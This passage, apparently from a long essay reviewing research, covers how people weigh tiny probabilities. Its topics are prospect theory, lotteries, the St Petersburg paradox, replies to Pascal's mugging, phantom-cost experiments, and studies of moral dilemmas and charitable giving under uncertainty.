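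Lockwood and colleagues estimate that buyers weight the jackpot as if its odds were about 1 in 1.4 million, which is 221 times the true probability. Tversky and Kahneman's curve would multiply the probability by about 2,000. The estimate of 221 depends on assumptions about how much people value large sums, but it suggests that the curve greatly overstates the weight people give to such long odds.

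People may buy lottery tickets for reasons other than misjudging the odds. Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a national sample and found that people believed, on average, that lotteries return 29% of the money as prizes, when the true figure is 60%. Many people therefore play even though they think the terms are worse than they are. The researchers estimate that Americans would spend 43% less if they had perfect self-control, good statistical skills and accurate beliefs about returns. That estimate is based on correlations, so the actual change might be different if people's biases disappeared. The remaining spending could reflect the pleasure of playing and of imagining a win. Someone who mainly wants an excuse to daydream may find a ticket worth $2 even if they don't overweight the odds.

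People sometimes choose a long shot even outside a conventional lottery. In *Leaving Money on the Table* (Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2025), 1,116 survey participants, mostly academics, could choose between a $5 gift card and a 1-in-20 chance of a $100 one. The two have the same expected value, but 57% chose the long shot, 25% chose the certain $5, and the rest declined payment. The researchers attribute this largely to inconvenience, since redeeming a gift card takes effort that may not seem worthwhile for $5. Overweighting the 1-in-20 chance would lead to the same choice, so the result can't show which was responsible.

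### What a one-in-a-million chance should cost

The most widely used model of such choices is cumulative prospect theory, the version of their theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. It combines the overweighting of small probabilities with a diminishing value of money. The model's central estimates put the value of winning x dollars at x^0.88, and the weight of a small probability p at close to p^0.61. A chance p of winning X dollars is then worth

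p^0.61 × X^0.88.

To convert this into a price, we can find the certain sum C that is worth the same amount. Setting C^0.88 equal to the expression above gives

C = p^(0.61/0.88) × X ≈ p^0.693 × X.

Now consider a fair $1 ticket, meaning one whose expected value is exactly $1. Its prize must be X = 1/p, so the ticket is worth

C ≈ p^0.693 / p = 1 / p^0.307.

As p gets smaller, C gets larger, so making the odds worse and raising the prize in proportion makes the ticket more attractive even though its expected value stays the same.

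| Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value | What the ticket is worth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | $8 |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $1 | $69 |
| 1 in a billion | $1 billion | $1 | $580 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | $10 quadrillion | $1 | $81,000 |

The figures would be lower if the model also counted the ticket's price as a loss, since people usually dislike losing money more than they enjoy winning it. If losses count twice as much as gains, a person would pay about $32 for the one-in-a-million chance instead of $69.

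Evidence from lotteries and coin games contradicts these prices. In the model, a 1-in-300-million chance of $300 million would be worth about $400, so raising the price of a lottery ticket by $1 should not deter anyone. But Lockwood and colleagues' estimates imply that a $1 increase reduces demand by roughly 40%. The St Petersburg game includes about a one-in-a-million chance of winning more than $1 million. The model values that chance alone at about $70, but Hayden and Platt's participants typically offered $1.50 for the whole game.

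The model gives the St Petersburg game an infinite value because it overweights small probabilities, as Blavatskyy (2005) showed in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*. Each further toss doubles the prize, which multiplies its value by 2^0.88, or about 1.84. It also halves the probability, which multiplies the weight by 2^−0.61, or about 0.66. Each ending is therefore worth about 21% more than the one before, and the total grows without limit. If people gave probabilities their true weight, each ending would be worth about 8% less than the one before, and the diminishing value of money would keep the total finite.

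In general, the total is finite only if the exponent for money is smaller than the exponent for probability. Blavatskyy compared estimates from eight studies and found that only two met this condition.

Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proved that cumulative prospect theory can assign an infinite value even to a gamble with a finite expected value. For example, if each tails multiplies the prize by 1.7 instead of 2, the game's expected value is $3.33, but its value in the model is still infinite. Rieger and Wang suggest either putting a ceiling on the value of money or replacing the weighting curve with one that limits how much tiny probabilities are exaggerated. Both changes would prevent infinite values, but neither follows from the choice data researchers used to fit the original model.

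The predicted prices also depend heavily on the estimates used. Camerer and Ho's study, one of the two that met Blavatskyy's condition, estimated an exponent of 0.37 for money and 0.56 for probability. With these exponents, the predicted price of a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million falls from $69 to less than a tenth of a cent. The St Petersburg game then has a finite value, and fair tickets become less attractive as the chance of winning shrinks.

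But both sets of estimates predict that people will pay a mugger who promises enough money, because neither sets an upper limit on the value of money and he can promise any amount. Suppose he asks for $5 and the chance that he will keep his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion. To persuade someone who goes by expected value, he must promise more than $50 quadrillion. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, about $620 billion is enough. With Camerer and Ho's, he must promise roughly 8 × 10²⁴ dollars.

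If people do refuse to pay at such odds, the standard model leaves out the reason. They might round tiny probabilities to zero, put a limit on how much any prize is worth to them, or disbelieve the offer. Unlike lotteries, which have a long public record of paying winners, the mugger can't point to anyone he has paid.

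## Why very large offers arouse suspicion

A lottery's odds stay the same when the jackpot grows, because they depend on the design of the game. But the chance that a mugger pays what he promises depends on his honesty, and a larger promise may make him harder to believe. Someone who ranks options by expected value could therefore refuse every offer he makes, as long as their belief in him falls fast enough as the promised payoff grows.

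### How fast belief has to fall

Suppose the mugger promises N happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, and p(N) is the probability that he will deliver them. The expected gain is N × p(N) days. The table gives this gain under four assumptions about how p(N) changes with N. In each case, the mugger has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping a promise of 1,000 days.

| Days promised | p stays the same | p falls as 1/√N | p falls as 1/N | p falls as 1/N² |
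|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1 millionth |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 billionth |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 32 | 0.001 | 1 trillionth |

If belief in the mugger's promise falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the promised payoff, the expected payoff stays the same and he gains nothing by promising more. If belief falls faster, promising more makes his offer less attractive. If it falls more slowly, a large enough promise will get him the wallet.

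Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives a reason to believe larger promises less. After someone makes a promise, the odds that they are honest equal the earlier odds multiplied by how likely an honest person is to make that promise, divided by how likely a liar is to make it. A liar can name any sum, but an honest person can promise only what they can pay. If fewer than a tenth as many people can pay ten times as much, and liars name both sums equally often, then making the offer ten times larger cuts the odds of honesty by more than a factor of ten.

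The argument that larger offers are less believable works well for money but less well for offers that depend on magic. A being who can create a quadrillion happy days might create a quintillion just as easily, so beyond some point, increasing the offer could stop making it less believable.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) use Bayes' theorem to argue that the mugger's request for a wallet is evidence that he lacks magic powers, because a being with such powers would hardly need it. Suppose one ordinary stranger in 1,000 would make this offer, but only one magical being in 100,000 would. The offer then makes it about 100 times less likely that the stranger has magic powers. However, the mugger can make up for a fixed reduction like this by promising 100 times as much.

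### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson argued in response to Yudkowsky's original post that belief in the mugger's promise should keep falling as the promise grows. In a world where one person's decision settles the fate of N others, only one inhabitant in N + 1 is in that position, so each should start with a probability of about 1/N of being that person. This reduction, known as the leverage penalty, grows in proportion to the mugger's number, no matter how many arrows he adds.

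In his 2013 post *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objected that such a low starting probability leaves a person unable to learn from even spectacular evidence. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the chance of hallucinating such a sight is 1 in 10³⁰. Seeing it can then multiply the odds that he is telling the truth by at most 10³⁰. If he threatens 10⁵² people, those odds are still no better than 1 in 10²². With 3↑↑↑↑3 people at stake, they remain negligible.

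The same demonstration could also force an expected value maximiser to pay. Multiplying N lives by a probability of 1/N gives one expected life, and ordinary doubts about magic reduce this to almost nothing. But a demonstration that multiplies the odds by 10³⁰ also multiplies the expected number of lives by nearly 10³⁰. The maximiser could then have to hand over five dollars while still almost certain that the mugger was lying.

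The penalty doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's mugger either. He offers the happy days to Pascal himself, so there is no crowd of people whose fate depends on Pascal.

### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance of receiving x days at 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so the expected gain is less than a millionth of a day whatever number the mugger names.

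The mugger gets around this by not saying what he will promise, so Pascal has to add up the expected gains from every promise the mugger might make. Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of x days is 1/2ˣ, which keeps the total tiny. The mugger then introduces his boss, who claims that for any promise of x days, another 2ˣ beings are silently promising the same. This cancels Pascal's 1/2ˣ, so every very large promise now adds nearly a millionth of a day to the total. Because there are infinitely many possible promises, the total is infinite, and it stays infinite when Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to allow for his doubts about the boss.

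Pascal can escape by choosing a probability that falls exponentially as the promised payoff x grows. But he admits that his only reason for choosing it is that it lets him keep his wallet.

Hiller and Hasan's own solution, the "many muggers" reply, is that Pascal has considered only what might happen if he pays. Some other being might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for *refusing*, and he has no reason to think this less likely than being rewarded for paying. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the loss of his wallet. The reply adapts an objection to Pascal's wager, that a god might reward only atheists.

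Under this argument, people can ignore a small probability only when an equally likely opposite possibility offsets it. If the mugger might knock Pascal out, stepping away reduces that risk, and doing so carries no equal risk to offset the benefit.

The possible rewards for paying and refusing cancel out only if they match very closely. With Bostrom's numbers, the mugger's promise has an expected value of 100 days. If the same reward for refusing is just 1% less likely, paying still brings an expected gain of one day, which is what the wallet is worth. If the mugger raises his promise to 10³⁰ days and the probabilities stay the same, a difference of one part in 100 trillion has the same effect. Balfour's mugger makes this objection in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, pointing out that being able to tell a far-fetched story about each option doesn't make the stories equally likely.

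Hiller and Hasan answer that, given what he knows, Pascal has no reason to expect more from handing over his wallet than from keeping it, or the reverse. This is fairly persuasive when the story involves beings from another dimension, especially as asking for a wallet makes the mugger less credible.

The argument that these tiny chances cancel out is less persuasive when the story could be true in the ordinary world. Balfour's mugger claims that buying him a £2 pint will keep the electricity on at a brewery that is secretly developing a vaccine against a coming plague. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. To cancel this out, Pascal would have to find an equally likely way that *not* buying the pint could save humanity. Hiller and Hasan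 believe that at least some risks of this kind do cancel, but they don't argue for it in detail.

### An honest long shot

Someone who refuses the mugger only because they don't believe him should accept a long shot with trustworthy odds. Kaczmarek's unpublished paper *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* illustrates this with two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for the same pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

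Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but he would pay the warlord and not the man. One difference is that the warlord's odds depend mostly on the weather. Adding more children doesn't make snow any less likely, so doubling their number doubles the expected value of paying her. The man, however, may just become harder to believe if he doubles the number of people in the other dimension.

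Kaczmarek's own suggestion is that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, those that could happen only if a theory they scarcely believe were true. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits what people already believe about weather, whereas believing in the spell would require them to abandon their understanding of how the world works.

Kaczmarek first considers a simpler rule, under which people may ignore anything that would force a big enough change in their picture of the world. This rule fails when someone is torn between two theories of physics and has built a device that will destroy the world if one of them is true. Switching on the device would be reckless, even if the other theory makes destruction absurd. He therefore makes outlandishness depend partly on how little a person believes the theories involved. This makes his rule more like rounding small probabilities to zero, except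 that it applies to theories about the world instead of individual events.

Kaczmarek acknowledges that the warlord could be lying too. He thinks many people share his reactions to the two offers, but his evidence is a few conversations, and some of the people he spoke to thought it reasonable to refuse both.

### When more money puts people off

Experiments with ordinary offers show that making an offer more generous can make people less willing to accept it. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. A phantom cost is a hidden drawback that someone imagines to explain why an offer is so generous.

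In the first experiment, a student approached people sitting alone on a university campus and offered them a leftover cookie. He offered some of them $2 to eat it. The analysis included 182 people. Of those offered no money, 39.4% ate the cookie, compared with only 20.5% of those offered $2. Many said they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

Doubt about the payment can't explain this result, because a person who expected never to receive the $2 would still have gotten a free cookie. The offer of money must have changed what people thought about the cookie or the man.

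Very high wages also made people less willing to take hypothetical jobs. Vonasch and colleagues asked people to imagine being construction workers who usually earned $15 an hour, then showed them a job advert with a wage between $5 and $960. Willingness to take the job rose until the wage reached $35 and then fell. On a scale from −10 to 10, it averaged 4.09 at $15 an hour and 0.58 at $960. In Iran, people who imagined being cleaners were most willing to take a job at twice the normal wage and less willing at 20 times the normal wage.

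Suspicion made these jobs less attractive, but it didn't lead most people to reject them outright. Even at $960 an hour, the average answer was slightly on the side of accepting.

An explanation for the generosity made people less suspicious. In one scenario, a woman in a park offered people $20 to walk down a particular path, and in some versions she explained that she would win a game show if they did. In another, a flight that should have cost over $200 sold for $15, and some people read that this was because the seats were small and uncomfortable.

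| Decision and scale | Ordinary offer | Generous offer, no explanation | Generous offer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk down the path (−3 to 3) | 1.56 | −0.56 | 0.70 |
| Take the cheapest flight (−10 to 10) | 5.26 | −1.07 | 1.44 |

Learning about the bad seats made people *more* willing to take the flight, apparently because they had imagined something worse, such as frequent crashes. A mugger might therefore do better to give a believable reason for needing the wallet than to promise more.

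People can also accept an offer they find suspicious. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 855 Americans imagined buying a used car listed at $31,500. A salesperson or a sales robot offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. The lower price made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the manager, but also more likely to buy. With a human seller, the odds of buying were 2.8 times as high at $5,000 as at $29,900.

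With a robot seller, the odds were 7.5 times as high. People considered the robot much less self-interested than the human and were less suspicious of the huge discount when it came from the robot. This fits the idea that people judge an offer partly by what they think the other side wants. But nobody spent real money, so the experiment may understate how much suspicion matters to real buyers.

### High pay as a warning

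People can also take a large payment as a warning of physical danger. In *When money talks*, Leuker, Samartzidis and colleagues (2020) asked 1,428 people to evaluate an imaginary Ebola vaccine trial that paid volunteers £50, £1,000 or £10,000. Of all respondents, 27% treated the £10,000 payment as a sign of risk.

Leuker and colleagues asked people how many of 100 volunteers would suffer side effects. Across the whole sample, the average estimate was much the same whether the payment was £50, £1,000 or £10,000. But 27% of people considered £1,000 a more ethical payment than £10,000. When the payment rose from £1,000 to £10,000, their estimates rose by about six volunteers per 100 more than those of people who considered £10,000 more ethical. Raising the payment from £50 to £1,000 made no clear difference to either group's estimates.

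The grouping makes it hard to tell which judgment came first. Respondents rated the ethics of the payments at the end of the survey, so some may have objected to £10,000 because they had already decided the trial was dangerous.

Other research on medical trials is also mixed. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* cites studies in which large payments did not change how people perceived the risks, and one that suggests they make people more cautious. *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, which is based on interviews with healthy volunteers, found that people thinking of enrolling are likely to link higher pay with greater risk. High pay seems to worry some people and not others, which fits Vonasch and colleagues' finding that distrustful people imagined more phantom costs than trusting people.

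### Replacing the stated odds

Stipulated probabilities exclude disbelief only if people accept them, and they often don't.

In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) tested this with two scenarios in which killing one person would save five. In one, a truck driver could swerve into a bystander instead of knocking a car with five passengers off a cliff. In the other, a gangster would shoot five hostages unless the participant pushed an innocent person off a cliff. In the second of two studies, 401 people read instructions that specified who "will die" and who "will not die" after each choice.

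On average, participants thought the stated deaths were about 77% likely and the stated survivals only about 54% likely. They were especially doubtful about survival in the hostage scenario, which they put at roughly 40%, compared with 68% in the truck scenario. They may have found it hard to believe that a gangster would keep his word.

These beliefs predicted their moral judgments. Among people who had to choose one of the two actions, 73% thought it morally better to kill one person in the truck scenario, compared with 41% in the hostage scenario. Once Shou and Song took people's own probability estimates into account, the difference between the scenarios was not statistically significant. In their first study, with 112 people, a significant difference remained.

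People might have adjusted their probabilities to justify a choice they had already made. To check this, Shou and Song gave some participants a third option in which nobody died. About nine in ten chose it, so they had no killing to justify, but their estimates for the original two options were similar to everyone else's.

Disbelief didn't explain every refusal to kill. Almost all participants, including those who judged killing one person to be worse, gave probabilities that implied it would save more lives on balance. Those who judged it worse must have had some other reason, such as a moral objection to killing.

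In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), Ryazanov and colleagues similarly found that people substituted their own estimates for the outcomes they had been told to accept, and that these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

This makes refusals hard to interpret in any thought experiment that fixes the odds. At the stated odds, the offer from Bostrom's mugger has an expected value of 100 days of life. But a reader who privately thinks the chance is less than a hundredth of the stated figure will value the offer at less than the wallet. That reader can refuse while following expected value perfectly, and an observer could mistake them for someone who rejects fanaticism.

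People may also replace a tiny probability with a *larger* one, since few have any sense of how small 1 in 10 quadrillion is. Someone who does this and still refuses the gamble objects to it more strongly than the stated odds suggest. Researchers therefore need to ask people what probability they had in mind.

### Testing for disbelief

No published experiment appears to have tested how ordinary people respond to Pascal's mugging. A suitable experiment would keep the stated odds the same and change where they come from. Each participant could pay $5 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. In one version, participants would read that a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping his promise to pay. In another, independent auditors would supervise a draw from a million tickets, and an insurer would guarantee the prize. Participants would also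 estimate their chance of receiving the money.

A person who refuses only because they don't believe the stranger should turn down the stranger's offer but enter the draw once the prize is large enough, while a person who rejects long shots should refuse both. If raising the prize makes the stranger less credible, it should also widen the gap between responses to the two offers.

Someone who distrusts strangers and rejects long shots would also refuse both the draw and the stranger's offer. To detect this, the researchers could improve the odds of the draw until the person accepted, then have the stranger offer the same stated odds. If the person still refused the stranger, distrust would be part of the reason.

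## Moral judgments about unlikely rescues and uncertain charities

Someone who trusts the odds and would gladly gamble with their own money may still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, or to kill some people to save others. Experiments on moral dilemmas and charitable giving show how people respond to uncertainty when others bear the consequences, although these experiments rarely test probabilities below 1%.

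### Killing a few people to save more

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, tested whether people weigh up numbers of lives when saving some people means killing others. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they would allow Harry, a character in one of the experiments, to kill 99 people to save 100. Absolutist deontologists think killing an innocent person is wrong however many others it would save. Threshold deontologists think killing is wrong unless it does enough good, so they might refuse to kill one person to save two but agree to kill one to save a city.

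In the first study, 110 people read about Harry, who could save a group from a terrorist attack only by killing bystanders or putting one at risk. Each person read one version of his plan and rated how confident they were that he should carry it out, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). The researchers counted any rating above zero as support.

| Harry's plan | Expected lives saved per expected death | Support |
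|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 people to save 100 | 1.01 | 27% |
| Kill 1 person to save 2 | 2 | 48% |
| Kill 1 person to save 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 person to save 2 | 100 | 81% |

Ryazanov and colleagues call the figure in the middle column the expected ratio. It is the number of people saved times the probability of saving them, divided by the number of people killed times the probability of killing them. For the last plan, this is (2 × 1) / (1 × 0.02) = 100.

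Each person judged only one plan, so nobody could change their answer as the numbers changed. But if the groups were otherwise alike, a rise in support from 27% to 80% means that at least half of people would reject the first plan and accept the third. Those people are neither consequentialists nor absolutists. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people each, so this estimate is rough. Ryazanov and colleagues also acknowledge that judgments can fit threshold deontology even if something else produces them.

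The ratio of lives saved to lives lost seems to matter more than the net number of lives saved. Killing 99 people to save 100 and killing one to save two both produce a net gain of one life, yet people rated the second plan much more favourably. In a follow-up with 135 people, support was 49% for killing one person to save two, 48% for killing 10 to save 20, and 59% for killing 100 to save 200. These differences were not statistically significant, and a similar study with a more detailed story also found no significant differences.

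This resembles the insensitivity to numbers of lives found in other experiments, but here it may reflect a principle. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that trading 100 lives for 200 can be seen as trading one life for two a hundred times. Someone who objects to that trade once has no obvious reason to accept it a hundred times.

Threshold deontology gives no reason to refuse Bostrom's mugger, because handing over a wallet kills nobody, but it would matter if a crueller mugger demanded that Pascal kill a bystander. An absolutist would always refuse. Suppose a threshold deontologist will kill whenever the expected ratio of lives saved to lives taken exceeds 100. If the chance that the mugger keeps his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion, he only has to promise to save more than 10¹⁸ people. A threshold based on the expected ratio therefore leads to fanaticism just as expected value does, though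 it requires a larger payoff.

### When the harm or the benefit is uncertain

Two larger studies by Ryazanov and colleagues tested whether the expected ratio is all that matters. Participants read about Bob, who can fire a rocket to destroy a missile heading for a house. The explosion may kill people standing in a field below.

In Study 3, with 616 people, the missile was certain to kill everyone in the house unless Bob fired. The researchers varied the chance that the explosion would kill the people in the field, and put more people there as the chance fell to keep the expected number of deaths the same. In one version, Bob could save five people by killing one for certain, and in another by taking a 1% chance of killing 100.

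In Study 4, with 603 people, the explosion was certain to kill the people in the field, and the researchers varied the chance that the missile would hit the house. Bob might have to kill one person to save two from certain death, or to protect 200 from a 1% chance of death. The table shows the share of participants who thought Bob should fire.

| Probability of the uncertain outcome | Uncertain harm, ratio 1.25 | Uncertain harm, ratio 2 | Uncertain harm, ratio 5 | Uncertain benefit, ratio 1.25 | Uncertain benefit, ratio 2 | Uncertain benefit, ratio 5 |
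|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 80% | 92% | 27% | 50% | 44% |
| 10% | 71% | 69% | 81% | 51% | 62% | 67% |
| 20% | 81% | 67% | 91% | 66% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 74% | 90% | 45% | 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 64% | 80% | 86% | 72% | 87% | 93% |

Each figure comes from only about 40 people, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. The probability of the harm had no detectable effect on support, but support fell sharply as the benefit became less likely. Across the three ratios, it was 84% when the benefit was certain, 60% when its chance was 10%, and 40% when its chance was 1%.

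Participants were less willing to kill to protect people from a small chance of death than from certain death, even when the expected number of lives saved per person killed was higher. Only 44% would kill one person to protect 500 from a 1% chance of death, which saves an expected five lives per person killed, whereas 72% would kill four people to save five from certain death, which saves 1.25.

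Rounding small chances to zero doesn't explain most of this fall. Support had already dropped by 24 percentage points at a 10% chance, which few people would treat as impossible. At 1%, two in five participants would still kill someone, so they can't have been ignoring the risk to the house.

The main problem with Study 4 is that it varied the chance that the people in the house were in danger, not the chance that Bob could save them, although Ryazanov and colleagues describe the variable as the probability of saving. In the 1% condition, the people in the house have a 99% chance of surviving if Bob does nothing. Participants may have objected to killing someone to protect people who probably didn't need protection, rather than to unlikely benefits in general.

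To separate these explanations, a study would need a missile that was certain to hit the house and a rocket with only a 1% chance of stopping it. The people in the house would then almost certainly die whatever Bob did. As it stands, Study 4 is more like Yudkowsky's threat than an unlikely rescue. If Yudkowsky's mugger is lying, nobody dies when his victim refuses to pay, just as nobody dies if Bob does nothing and the missile misses.

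The results are also harder to interpret because the house contained more people when the risk to each was lower. Someone who values 200 lives at much less than a hundred times the value of two would find the 1% condition a poor trade even if they gave the probability its full weight. But this doesn't easily explain Study 3, where participants showed no clear preference between certainly killing one person and a 1% chance of killing 100. Someone with those values should have found the 1% chance much more acceptable.

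Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people are risk-averse about saving lives, and consider this consistent with prospect theory. But the theory predicts that people seek risk when gains are very unlikely. If we apply Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for money to lives, a 1% chance of saving 200 people is worth about three times as much as saving two for certain, yet participants preferred to save two for certain.

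Their other explanation is that people think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. Someone with no strict duty to save anyone may be free to prefer a certain benefit to an uncertain one with the same expected value, but has no such freedom when deciding whom to put at risk. This would explain why uncertainty mattered only for the benefit. However, these studies can't easily test this explanation, because the people in the house also needed help less as the benefit became less likely.

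### Gambling with fifty lives

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked participants to imagine operating a ship in a storm and finding 50 people on a remote island. All 50 needed help, and rescuing them didn't require killing anyone. Some participants chose between saving 45 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving all 50. Others chose between saving 5 for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving all 50. In each case, both options save the same number of people in expectation. If participants chose the certain rescue, a lottery would decide who survived.

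Yeo asked whether it was morally required to choose the sure rescue (moral risk aversion), morally required to choose the gamble (moral risk seeking), or permissible to choose either (moral risk neutrality). He argues that earlier questions were too vague to distinguish these answers. For example, someone confident that a captain "should" gamble might think that the captain must gamble or only that gambling is a good choice.

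Other participants considered a toxic gas leak on a factory floor with 50 people. They could concentrate the gas so that it certainly killed some of them, or disperse it and risk killing everyone. The numbers were the same as in the rescue.

Risk-seeking and risk-neutral answers were common in both scenarios, and risk-averse answers were the least common. Yeo found no evidence that the answers depended on whether the gamble had a 10% or a 90% chance of success. With money, the odds usually do affect whether people gamble.

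There are reasonable arguments for each answer. A cautious person might reject the gamble to avoid the risk that all 50 people die. Someone who values solidarity might take it to give everyone a chance of surviving together. Each islander has the same chance of survival under both options, 90% in one version and 10% in the other, but under the gamble they live or die as a group. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors therefore has no reason to prefer either option.

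Yeo's results are weak evidence for any of this. Of 400 participants, 199 failed an attention check, which left 98 usable answers about the rescue and 103 about the gas. The three answers did not differ significantly in popularity in either scenario. People who clicked at random would also produce an even split, and some of them may have passed the check. With about 50 people at each probability, Yeo could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, he had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it changed the share choosing an answer by at least about 30 percentage points.

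A second experiment, with 189 usable responses out of another 400, concerned risks to one person. In one scenario, participants found someone who had been poisoned and chose between two antidotes. One would certainly give the person nine more years of life, while the other had a 90% chance of giving them ten. In another version, the choice was between one certain year and a 10% chance of ten years. Answers again split almost evenly. But when the same options were the effects of a gas leak, the neutral answer was clearly the most popular, which random clicking can't explain. The probability made no detectable difference in either scenario.

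Yeo stated both how many people would live and how many would die, because the wording of such choices can affect the answers. In a well-known 1981 problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. People tended to prefer the certain option when the descriptions gave the number saved and the gamble when the descriptions gave the number who would die. Yeo reports that Mandel later found no such difference when the descriptions said what would happen to everyone. People may read "400 are saved" as "at least 400 are saved", which would make the certain option better than the researchers intended.

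Several differences between the studies could explain why probability mattered in Ryazanov and colleagues' Study 4 but not in Yeo's experiments:

| Feature | Ryazanov and colleagues, Study 4 | Yeo, island rescue |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts | The group will probably survive when the stated chance is low | Everyone needs rescuing |
| Cost of acting | Certain death of one or four people | None |
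| What changes as the probability falls | The group in danger gets larger | The sure rescue saves fewer people |
| Range of probabilities | 1% to 100% | 10% to 90% |
| Answers analysed | 603 | 98 |

The first two differences seem the most important. A participant who refuses to kill someone over a small risk to others could, without being inconsistent, choose an unlikely rescue for people who will otherwise die. But the smaller sample and narrower range could also explain the different results. In Study 4, support rose by only about 8 percentage points as the chance increased from 10% to 50%, and Yeo's experiment would probably have missed an effect that small.

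Yeo also compares his findings with a 2021 study by Ryazanov and others, in which the probability of *harm* did affect people's judgments. He notes that their scenarios mixed benefits and harms, while each of his involved only one or the other. The 2021 result also makes it harder to interpret Study 3, where the probability of harm had no detectable effect.

### Charities with uncertain results

Participants give up nothing when they judge imaginary rescues. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) gave 1,506 people in the UK real money to keep or donate. They analysed 1,245 responses after excluding people who failed more than one comprehension or attention check.

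Participants earned 75 pence by completing surveys. They then saw two charities, one chosen at random from each of two groups of three, and could donate to one of them or keep all the money. The "sure-thing" charities treated parasitic worms, gave cash to poor people or provided mosquito nets. The "probabilistic" charities worked to prevent nuclear war, epidemics or disasters caused by artificial intelligence. Only 36% of participants donated, and 85% of donors chose the sure-thing charity.

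Later, participants earned more money and each saw just one charity. Of those who saw a sure-thing charity, 36% donated, compared with 23% of those who saw a probabilistic one. Donors gave an average of 27 pence to the sure-thing charities and 21 pence to the probabilistic ones. As a result, the sure-thing charities raised about twice as much per person asked.

Participants' general attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes measured these attitudes with a game in which people could open up to 25 boxes. Each box was worth 2 pence, but one contained a bomb that would wipe out their winnings. About 84% of participants opened fewer boxes than someone maximising expected value would have. Yet the most cautious players were no more likely than others to prefer the sure-thing charities. Numeracy, empathy and optimism did not predict the choice between the two kinds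 of charity either.

When participants saw a single charity, those whose past giving suggested that they cared about results, and not about the good feeling of giving, were relatively more likely to donate to the probabilistic charities. We would expect this if such people are drawn to a small chance of doing a great deal of good. But this characteristic did not predict which charity people chose from a pair, and the researchers tested several characteristics, so the one significant result could be a coincidence.

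Donors' beliefs about impact were more closely related to their choices. Those who chose the probabilistic charity tended to rate it as more impactful than other donors did. However, they gave these ratings after choosing, so they may have been justifying their decision.

The experiment can't show how much the odds mattered, because the charities also had very different aims. A person might prefer mosquito nets because they care more about malaria than about artificial intelligence, not because nets are more certain to work. Participants also may not have seen the probabilistic charities as long shots. When another 101 people rated how likely each charity was to succeed on a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating was 4 for all three probabilistic charities and between 6 and 8 for the sure-thing charities.

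Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes tried to deal with this by removing the charities' names and aims from the descriptions some participants read. They also tested whether a short lesson on expected value would make people favour the probabilistic charities. A comparison group read a nonsensical lesson on "midontic decision-theory", an invented theory that gave the same advice. Too few people donated for either test to be conclusive.

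### Risk as an excuse to keep the money

People deciding whether to donate their own money have a motive to emphasise the chance of failure. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. She first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each of 100 Stanford students valued as much as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30 among the 57 students in her main analysis. Another 42 would not give up the $10 even for a $30 donation, so she excluded them from it.

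The students then valued risky donations in two situations. For example, a student might consider an $18 donation to the Red Cross as good as $10 for themselves. In the gamble, the Red Cross has a 95% chance of receiving the $18 and otherwise gets nothing. In one situation, the student chooses between this gamble and a smaller, certain donation. In the other, the student chooses between the gamble and money to keep.

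The 5% risk reduced the value of the donation by 8% on average in the first situation, but by 32% in the second. For this student, the gamble would be as good as a certain donation of about $16.56. Yet the student would keep any sum above about $6.80 rather than let the gamble go ahead. The odds are the same in both situations, so the student seems to mind the risk much more when it gives a reason to keep the money.

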